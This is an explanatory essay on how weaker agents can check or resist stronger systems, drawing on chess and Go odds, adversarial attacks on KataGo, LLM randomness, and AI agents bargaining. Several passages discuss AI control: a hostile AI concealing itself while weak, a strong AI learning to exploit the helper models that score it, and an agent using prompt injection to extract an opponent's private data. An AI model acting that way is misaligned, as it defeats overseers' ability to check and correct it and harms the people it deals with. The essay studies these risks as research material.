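# Can a weaker agent check or resist a much stronger AI system?

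## What capability asymmetry is and what a weaker agent can fall back on

Capability asymmetry is a lasting gap in computing power, skill, information or control between two agents, which may be people, programs or institutions. In research on AI oversight, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the gap between a strong AI model that argues a case and the weaker human or model that judges it. The terms "weaker agent" and "stronger system" apply to the two parties in every such contest.

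An extreme case is a small program running on a computer that belongs to a far stronger AI. All of the program's inputs come through the AI's hardware, including the clock, which the AI can set to any time. The AI can also copy the program, pause it for a year or reset it to an earlier state, possibly without leaving any trace in its memory, so the program can't tell how many times it has run.

The program can still do arithmetic. If its owner gives it a 600-digit number and two supposed factors, it can multiply them and compare the result with the number, even though it could never have found the factors itself. This check is sound as long as the owner leaves the processor and memory alone, which the program can't confirm. So it can perhaps know something about numbers, but it can know very little about the outside world and do almost nothing that its owner doesn't permit.

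Most real cases are milder. An amateur will lose to a strong chess engine, but the amateur owns the laptop it runs on and can turn it off.

### Four advantages, two tasks

The amateur and the small program are both badly outmatched, but in different ways. A stronger party can have four distinct kinds of advantage. Computing power is how many operations a system can perform and how much memory it has for them. Skill is what the system achieves with those resources. A well-designed chess program on a phone beats a bad one on a supercomputer. Information is knowing facts that the other party doesn't. Control of the environment is power over the other party's inputs, memory, clock and hardware, including the power to copy, pause or reset it.

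Experimenters sometimes use one kind of gap as a stand-in for another. In several earlier studies of AI debate, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, which is a gap in information. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no private text and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before non-experts and before models that score lower on standard benchmarks, so their gap is mainly one of skill. Showing the judge the hidden text closes an information gap, but a less skilled judge may be unable to follow the argument even after reading everything.

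A system can also be much more skilled than a person at a task without having more control outside it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a chess novice who can't imagine everything a top program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board, however well it plays.

Against any of these advantages, a weaker agent may try to verify or resist. Verifying means establishing that what the stronger system says or does is correct without matching its ability, for example by multiplying two proposed factors to check that they give the original number. Resisting can mean hiding from the stronger system, protecting something from it, or disabling it, and a method that achieves one of these may not achieve the others. Encryption can hide a file's contents without preventing someone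 from deleting the file. A backup in a vault protects against deletion, but the opponent may already have read the file. Verifying also helps little with resisting. A chess player can confirm that an engine's announced checkmate in five is correct and will still lose.

### What a rating gap predicts

Of the four advantages, skill has the best-known measure. The Elo rating, which the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number, and the gap between two numbers yields an expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For the weaker player:

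expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

With no gap, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. With a gap of 400 points, it gives 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With a gap of 800 points, it gives 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, because every 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a slightly different curve and gives the weaker player 8% for gaps of 392 to 411 points. The table rounds the weaker player's chances to zero for gaps above 735 points.

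An expected score of 9% can come from nine wins in a hundred games or from eighteen draws and no wins. For an agent that only needs to survive, a draw may be enough.

Rating skill with a single number also assumes that differences in skill add up along one scale. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that this can fail even in games without a cycle like that in rock-paper-scissors, where every option loses to another. Suppose player A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player, since A usually beats each of the others. But B collects more points overall (0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, against A's 1.10), so Elo ranks B above A and wrongly predicts that B will usually beat A.

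How much a capability gap matters also depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied the Elo formula to contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it. They rated each model separately in the two roles, and distinguished its general rating from its rating at a particular task. In their model, a player below some minimum of general ability is hopeless at the task, as a toddler is at chess. Above that minimum, task skill rises with general ability until it reaches a ceiling, after which extra general ability makes no difference. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, always draw, even if one is much better at other things.

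To test this, Engels and colleagues had language models write programs for a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings flattened out once the models were good enough to find the best strategy, which is simply to land on 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. A child who knows this strategy and moves first will beat any opponent. A weaker agent that can influence which game is played should look for games with a best strategy this simple.

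All of this assumes that the rules hold. Elo ratings come from games in which neither player can read the other's notes, stop the other's clock or take back a move, so they measure skill with each player's information and control held fixed.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

In most contests the weaker agent has no perfect strategy to memorise and has to reason about an opponent it can't fully follow. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes this problem. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a human of amplified intelligence and got a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that said "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. So the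 better the opponent, the less a weaker player can foresee its moves, though the player becomes surer of losing.

The entry uses a thought experiment to separate these two beliefs, which seem to conflict. An observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its move at random from exactly those probabilities. On every turn the observer has the same expectations about both players' next moves, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An odd move from Deep Blue suggests an advantage that the observer missed, whereas an odd move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A reasoner with limited computing power can hold both sets of beliefs, but one with unlimited computing power couldn't, because it would work out every line of play to the end.

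Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that whoever approves the design of a more capable agent must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. The exception is very simple, closed settings where the best possible play is already known. Elsewhere, a weaker agent gains little by preparing for particular moves and needs something that works whatever the stronger agent does.

### Matching pennies

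The game of matching pennies is a small example from game theory. A stronger system and a weaker agent each lay down a coin, heads or tails, and reveal them together. The stronger system takes a penny from the weaker agent if the coins match and gives it one if they differ. The stronger system can exploit any habit in the weaker agent's choices. If it predicts them with 70% accuracy, it wins 70 rounds out of 100 and ends up 40 pennies ahead.

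Now suppose the weaker agent tosses a fair coin and plays whichever side lands up. If the opponent plays heads with probability q, the chance of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 for every q. The weaker agent therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, weak or strong, because there is nothing to predict. It doesn't come out ahead on average either, and over a hundred rounds luck will typically move the balance by about ten pennies. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) applies the same idea to rock-paper-scissors, using a prompting method that makes a language model's choices properly random to defend it against a strong opponent.

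The defence depends on the toss staying private. An opponent that can see the weaker agent's coin before laying down its own can match it and win every round. If the opponent controls the computer the small program runs on, it can read the toss from memory. It can also let each round finish, reset the program whenever the coins differ, and keep only the rounds it won, which works even if the program makes a fresh toss each time.

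A player whose coin tosses are private can still lose if there are too few of them. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) calculates how much. Suppose a player has 80 coin tosses to spread over 100 rounds, and the opponent knows the player's method but not the tosses. The opponent lists all 2^80 sequences of play that the tosses could produce. Each round, it predicts the move that appears in most of the remaining sequences, then crosses out those that the player's actual move rules out. When the list splits evenly, the opponent gains nothing on average but eliminates half the list. When every remaining sequence has the same move, the opponent is certain to win a penny. The list can halve only 80 times, so over 100 rounds the opponent finishes at least 20 pennies ahead on average. In general, a player who is short of tosses for a fraction γ of the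 rounds loses at least γ pennies per round on average, and a player with no tosses loses every round.

Nobody can list 2^80 sequences quickly, so against an opponent with realistic computing power, a player can replace a long run of coin tosses with a short random seed. The player stretches the seed with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure whose output no fast program can tell from true randomness. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the result from pennies to general repeated two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and good play requires randomness. If one-way functions don't exist, an opponent with realistic computing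 power can profit from a player that uses too few tosses. A weaker agent that saves on tosses therefore relies on an unproved assumption, which it could avoid by tossing a fresh private coin every round.

### Language models with coins and secrets

People are bad at producing random sequences in their heads, and language models are worse. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to pick one of two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier letter every time. A tool that returned random numbers cut average errors from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

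In an actual game of matching pennies with uneven prizes, the tool helped only the models that used it. Gemma 4 drew a number in only 7% of its decisions once its own prize went up. In one reply without the tool, it wrote that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one," and picked. Even with the tool available, an informed opponent could earn roughly 4 to 14% above its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster could measure this because the experimenter controlled the setting. Each open-weight model answered every version of a question 40 times, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others, which exposed habits that an opponent who met the model once would not see.

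Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an agent can't keep a secret across turns if its only memory is the public conversation. Suppose the agent is hosting a game of hangman, and both "jazz" and "fuzz" fit the conversation so far. If the player guesses J, the agent should say yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But its reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be reliably right for both words. Chat models have this limitation when the interface discards their hidden reasoning between turns.

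Baldelli and colleagues tested this by splitting the game into parallel copies after four turns, then asking one copy to reveal its word and the others about different candidates. Four open-weight models gave consistent answers in 2 to 12% of games. With a private notepad that the system rewrote every turn, the figure rose to between 76 and 100%. The notepad is hidden only from the other player, so whoever runs the system can read it.

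### Five things to look for

Small changes to the game of pennies show five resources that can make up for a lack of ability. In each case, from chess to a rogue AI, the outcome depends on which of these resources the weaker side has.

1. Private state is information, such as a key or a coin toss, that the other party can neither read nor alter. The fair-coin defence has no other ingredient.
2. Some claims are easy to check. At the end of a round both pennies lie on the table, and the weaker agent can count its losses without any idea how its opponent chose. A claim that some policy will turn out well in twenty years has no such table.
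3. A lead in material or time can outlast a difference in skill. A player with 100 pennies can't go broke in a 50-round game, even against an opponent who reads every toss. The lead runs out if the game goes on long enough.
4. Control of the setting may belong to the weaker side. If the weaker agent can make its opponent lay down a coin first, face up, it wins every round with no skill and no randomness at all.
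5. An independent second party can do what the weaker agent can't do alone. A referee who holds each coin until both are in puts an end to peeking. This fails if the referee secretly works for the opponent, so the independence needs checking too.

The fourth resource matters most for the present relation between people and AI. Developers choose what their models read and remember, and can copy, pause and reset them, as the experiments with pennies and hangman show. People therefore have control over models that outperform them at many tasks. They would lose that control over a superintelligence running on its own hardware. In some experiments, such as those of Engels and colleagues, a less capable model acts as the overseer of a more capable one.

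Control over a process is less useful to someone who doesn't understand it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which discusses the handover of AI research to AI systems, therefore defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written output for errors. It uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, and treats this gap as the measure of trouble. Automation could widen or narrow the gap. An organisation with the expertise, staff and monitoring tools for oversight can still forgo it to save money or through negligence.

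## Chess with missing pieces and the flaw in Go programs

A strong chess player can give a much weaker opponent a real contest by giving odds, which means starting the game with one or more pieces missing. Anyone can count the missing pieces and repeat the game, so odds can be used to measure how large a lead makes up for a given lack of skill. In the usual scoring, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

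In 2023 the blogger titotal played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of its pieces removed. The resulting post, *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, put the human side's rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, a gap that gives the human about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game. With Stockfish's queen missing, titotal won nine games out of ten. With both its bishops missing, the score was about even. With a rook missing, titotal lost some 20 games before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to win one.

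The human tried to leave nothing undefended and exchanged pieces whenever possible. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights have been exchanged, the count is 27 against 18, so the 9-point lead has grown from 30% to 50% of Stockfish's total, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The games at rook odds were much harder than those at two-bishop odds, although the starting lead was only one point smaller. titotal attributes this to the rook usually staying in its corner until late in the game. During the opening Stockfish was in effect playing with equal forces, and by the time the human's extra rook came into play, most of the lead had gone.

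A player also needs some skill to use a lead. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who played without his queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably blunder a piece anyway.

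### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish is a poor test of what a strong player can do from a losing position, since nobody designed it for that. An ordinary engine looks for the move that works best against the best replies. A master giving odds to a pupil would set a trap, but an engine that is a queen down has little basis for choosing a trap over a quiet exchange of pieces, because every move loses against the best replies.

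So do the odds bots built on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. A reader's reply under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bots' online games, describes how they work. The developers train the bots' networks against Maia, a program that imitates human play, so the networks learn which positions people tend to get wrong. At first, extra calculation made the bots play worse, because beyond about 1,000 steps the search found how an opponent could refute its best traps. The developers deal with this through a setting called contempt, which makes the search assume a weaker opponent.

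The bots improved quickly. One of them starts without its queen while the human starts without a knight. An early post from the project, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, rated this bot at about 2250 in rapid games on the chess website Lichess. It rated another bot, which starts without its queen against a human with all their pieces, at about 1800. By March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) rated the queen-for-knight bot at about 2800 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

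According to *Queen for Knight challenge*, a forum post, players below the level of FIDE master (a title that requires a rating of 2300) generally can't win a blitz match even when their opponent starts without a queen. titotal, rated about 1100, had found the same handicap easy to exploit against Stockfish. titotal doesn't mention a clock, so thinking time may account for part of the difference.

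### Rook odds in Jerusalem

Online results somewhat overstate the bots' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that people who start winning tend to stop or move on to smaller odds, and that many copy the bot's fast pace and play worse as a result. An in-person match with slow games and prize money avoids most of these problems.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports on a match held on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players at a Jerusalem chess club played odds games against Leela. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. Its opponents in those 31 games had an average rating of 2166, and the best was an international master rated 2463. Leela won 18 of them, drew 8 and lost 5.

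That makes 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces would score the same against this field. The true figure may be higher, since 12 of the 17 opponents were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2400 to score 50% in slow games at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. The knight figure is less certain, since Leela played only two of the Jerusalem games at knight odds, winning both.

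People had to play almost perfectly to beat Leela. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%. Some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Leela kept the position full of threats and wore down its opponent's lead until a serious mistake made the game close. It then usually won through smaller mistakes, and rarely because of one obvious blunder. Masters can generally see through such complications given enough time, but in a long game they eventually overlook something or run short of time. In the five games that people won, they found clever exchanges that led to simple endgames where their extra material was decisive.

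Exchanges help even a player without much talent, because they leave the bot with fewer possible moves. Another reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess ever, beat the bot after about ten tries when it started without its bishops and knights. Late in such a game the bot may have only a king and a rook, with so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger before playing and didn't need to foresee a superhuman plan.

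Going through the list takes time, and the results depend heavily on how much time the players have. From February 2025 the rook-odds bot played 59 blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its level in Jerusalem. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a blitz match 14–2 at knight odds and another 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is even faster.

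In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games against the queen-for-knight bot. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organiser allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize, by 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost 25–32. Leela often steered games into closed positions, where it is hard to make progress without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move helped a lot.

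These players needed wins, but draws were easier to get because Leela often accepts a repetition of moves while still far behind. In Jerusalem, people won or drew 13 of the 31 rook-odds games.

### Two extra stones against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Go also has handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone start against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and won a three-game match 2–1. Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Such estimates are for games between equally strong players. Shin had lost the first game from the same start, and few people in the Go world had expected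 him to win the match.

Shin won by limiting KataGo's options. He opened the second game with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board at once, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also avoided fights where he could. When a strong program starts a fight or leaves a group of its stones in danger, human opponents tend to assume that it has already worked out the answer, which affects their nerves and their choices. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5.

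The match terms also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking. In *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신* (김, 2026), Shin says he didn't beat AI but narrowed the gap.

Years before Shin's series win, a researcher beat a KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games without any handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo.

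### A bad player that beats KataGo

The researcher had learned how to do it from another program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an attacker solely to beat it. KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself, whereas the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it calculated ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker began by playing at random, the team first matched it with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or to one that calculated more.

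The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The new attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the program's search through possible continuations. KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

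The attacker is still a bad Go player that even novices can beat. An amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The attacker wins by exploiting one particular blunder by KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stays high even many moves after it has irreversibly lost, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

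In one game that the website analyses, the encirclement takes more than 100 moves. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports David Wu's suggestion that programs like KataGo, which he created, struggle to judge groups that loop around and connect to themselves. Such groups are rare in normal games, so a program that learns from playing itself has hardly any experience of them.

People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, winning more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, more than four times the size of Shin's. A human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

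### Practice against a frozen copy

The attacker had less skill and computing power than KataGo but much more control over the environment. Wang and colleagues could not read the numbers that make up KataGo's network, but they could run the network on any position as often as they liked. They could also start again after every loss and choose how strong a version to face, and the copy of KataGo they played did not learn from its defeats. A player who met KataGo only in tournaments would have had none of these advantages and would probably never have found the blunder. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, and nobody was known to have exploited it.

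Much of the attacker's success depended on practice against its particular opponent. It won only 3.5% and 6.1% of games against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two other superhuman Go programs that it had never practised on. After Wu added looped positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, the original attacker stopped winning almost entirely, with no wins in 50 games against one of the new versions at just 32 visits. After more practice against the new KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

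Using the flaw takes much less access than finding it. The human expert needed only the game records, and other people have since beaten several other Go programs with the same method.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first, which KataGo's developers had adopted, starts a small share of training games from looped positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and the defender then learned to stop it. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so KataGo might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe,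 which fails on large rings.

None of the three defenses held up. The table also includes the undefended program for comparison and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| Looped positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
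| Looped positions in training (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Looped positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or a different shape inside. People can barely tell the variations apart and find them all equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one did not carry over to the next. One attacker found a new method, which got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues put that version's threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

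The defences had some effect. In the nine-round experiment, each new defender beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time. A fresh attacker that had played no part in the earlier rounds won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack takes relatively little computing power, but finding the attacks to train on took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or letting the defender keep learning during an attack, so that the attacker would no longer have a frozen copy to train against.

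Later work has reduced the weakness further. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined both kinds of network in one program and cut an attacker's success rate from about 70% to 24%. That rate is still remarkable against a superhuman player, and the earlier defences also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against them. We can learn little about this weakness from Shin's victory in 2026, since he won by ordinary territorial play.

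### Where the rules aren't fixed

In chess and Go, both players know from the first move that they are opponents. They can see the whole board, count the lead and be sure that none of their pieces will change sides. titotal lists what a conflict with a powerful AI would add: secret information, many more possible strategies, new technology, defection and betrayal. All of these favour the more intelligent side. But people's lead could be far larger than a queen, for instance if they caught a rogue AI while it still depended on them for electricity and servers. One reader of titotal objected that catching it early is itself a battle of wits, because a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak.

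In titotal's 2023 experiment, a queen looked like a safe lead for an amateur, but the opponent had not been trained to play without one. Two years later, much stronger players were losing to Leela with the same lead. How big a head start needs to be depends on the opponent, so a margin that is safe against today's system may be too small against its successor.

Exchanging pieces is roughly comparable to AI control, which tries to get useful work out of a possibly hostile AI while restricting what it can do. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* makes this comparison but argues that the main problem is getting good research from the AI. A chess player knows who has won, but it takes a great deal of human labour to tell good research from research that an AI has learned to make look good. When the work disappoints, developers will keep training cleverer systems and giving them more tools.

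Hidden flaws are probably common outside Go. Image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them, and Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, though they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Finding a flaw depends on who gets to practise, and at present developers do, because they control their own models. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay on AI control, adds that people who test safety measures by attacking them can try again if an attack fails, whereas an AI that fails and gets caught will probably be much worse off.

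Against a rogue AI running on its own hardware, these positions would be reversed. People might have no up-to-date copy to practise on, and each failed attempt would give the AI a chance to learn. The best substitute for a copy would be a related system. The ring attack came from practice on the open-source KataGo, and people have used the attack to beat FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. A weaker side that keeps copies of earlier or similar models might find flaws that carry over, although it could not be sure until it tried.

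The same kind of flaw can undermine the weaker side's own tools. Most plans for making a strong AI safe use helper models to train or check it, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, argues that the strong AI may learn to exploit these helpers. If a helper scores the AI's answers throughout training, the AI can practice against it, as the Go attacker did. A single test at the end gives the AI much less opportunity to learn an exploit, because it can't use trial and error and may know little about what the test involves. The essay estimates a 35% chance that such exploits will always remain a serious danger, and a 20% chance of a solution before AI transforms society.

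People have predictable weaknesses too, and Leela's odds bots exploit them. The bots' networks trained against Maia, a model of human play, much as the Go attacker trained against a copy of KataGo. In chess, however, the stronger side trained against a model of the weaker one. Maia imitates the average of many people's play, so the bots have learned only which mistakes are common. A future version could use one opponent's past games to prepare for the mistakes that person is likely to make.

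## Bargaining between a stronger and a weaker AI agent

Someone who bargains badly may never find out. Suppose a seller would take anything above $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, and they bargain over how to divide the $50 between their limits. If the seller's agent settles for $38, the seller gains $8 and has no reason to suspect that another agent would have gained them $35.

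This example uses real prices but invented limits. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of the company's staff. A weaker agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and a stronger one sold the same bike for $65.

### One market, run four times

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let its AI model, Claude, buy and sell for them for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack in ordinary English. They didn't consult their owners before agreeing to a deal, and no human could step in.

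Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned how the markets differed, and which one was real, only after filling in a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

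Anthropic assigned the models at random, so many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions. Anthropic could therefore compare each of these people's results with the two models.

In the mixed markets, people closed 2.07 more deals on average when their agent was Opus rather than Haiku. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price, or about an eighth of the $20.05 mean. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 effect of a Haiku buyer, probably in part because the two averages cover different goods.

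Some of Opus's advantage came from asking for more before any haggling began. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested agents bid it up to $65. Haiku offered the same ruby for $40 and let a buyer talk the price down to $35. Anthropic also warns that the completed deals weren't a random sample, so the price estimates may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising trades.

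Some participants wanted a tough negotiator, while others wanted their colleagues to think of them as nice. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect. Buyers who gave them didn't pay less. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for almost all of the difference.

### What the participants noticed

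In the survey, people rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 or 7 meant that the deal badly favoured one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. People were more satisfied with their Opus deals by 0.2 points out of 7, which could easily be chance.

Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. They had far more information than an ordinary customer would, because Anthropic had shown them all four outcomes side by side.

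The ranking is weak evidence that people don't care which model they get. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the test could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. People also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, so someone who badly wanted a bike might reasonably prefer the market in which they got one, even at a poor price.

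The fairness ratings are more informative because they concern individual deals, yet they do not reflect the difference in price. This is understandable for second-hand goods, since few people know what a used folding bike should cost and a price that is $2.50 too high is hard to tell from a fair one.

All the participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues using money their employer gave them. With more at stake, people would probably check more carefully. Most would look up comparable sales before buying a house, for example. But real markets also contain people who profit from hiding a bad deal, and Anthropic did little to make its market competitive.

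In a much larger contest, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one of them, an agent tried to extract private information from its opponent through prompt injection, which means planting text that another AI will mistake for an instruction. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed this from the Financial Times in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026).

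### Other goods and newer models

Anthropic's second market experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), had a better measure of success. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes and ranked ten books by how much they wanted them. The researchers could then score each agent against its owner's ranking. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and bad trading contributed much less.

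Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions, though this time the instructions seem to have had some effect. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网, while some of the more cooperative ones knowingly accepted a less-wanted book so that everyone would get something.

In simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate, the weaker side also lost money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared bargaining between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with bargaining in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7 to 14% less. Because the goods included real estate, the average payment was about $1.4 million, so an extra 2% came to almost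 $30,000. Stanford HAI's article about this work, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), describes the 14% as lost profit. But the 14% is a drop in payments, so if the seller's costs stayed the same, profit would fall by more than 14%.

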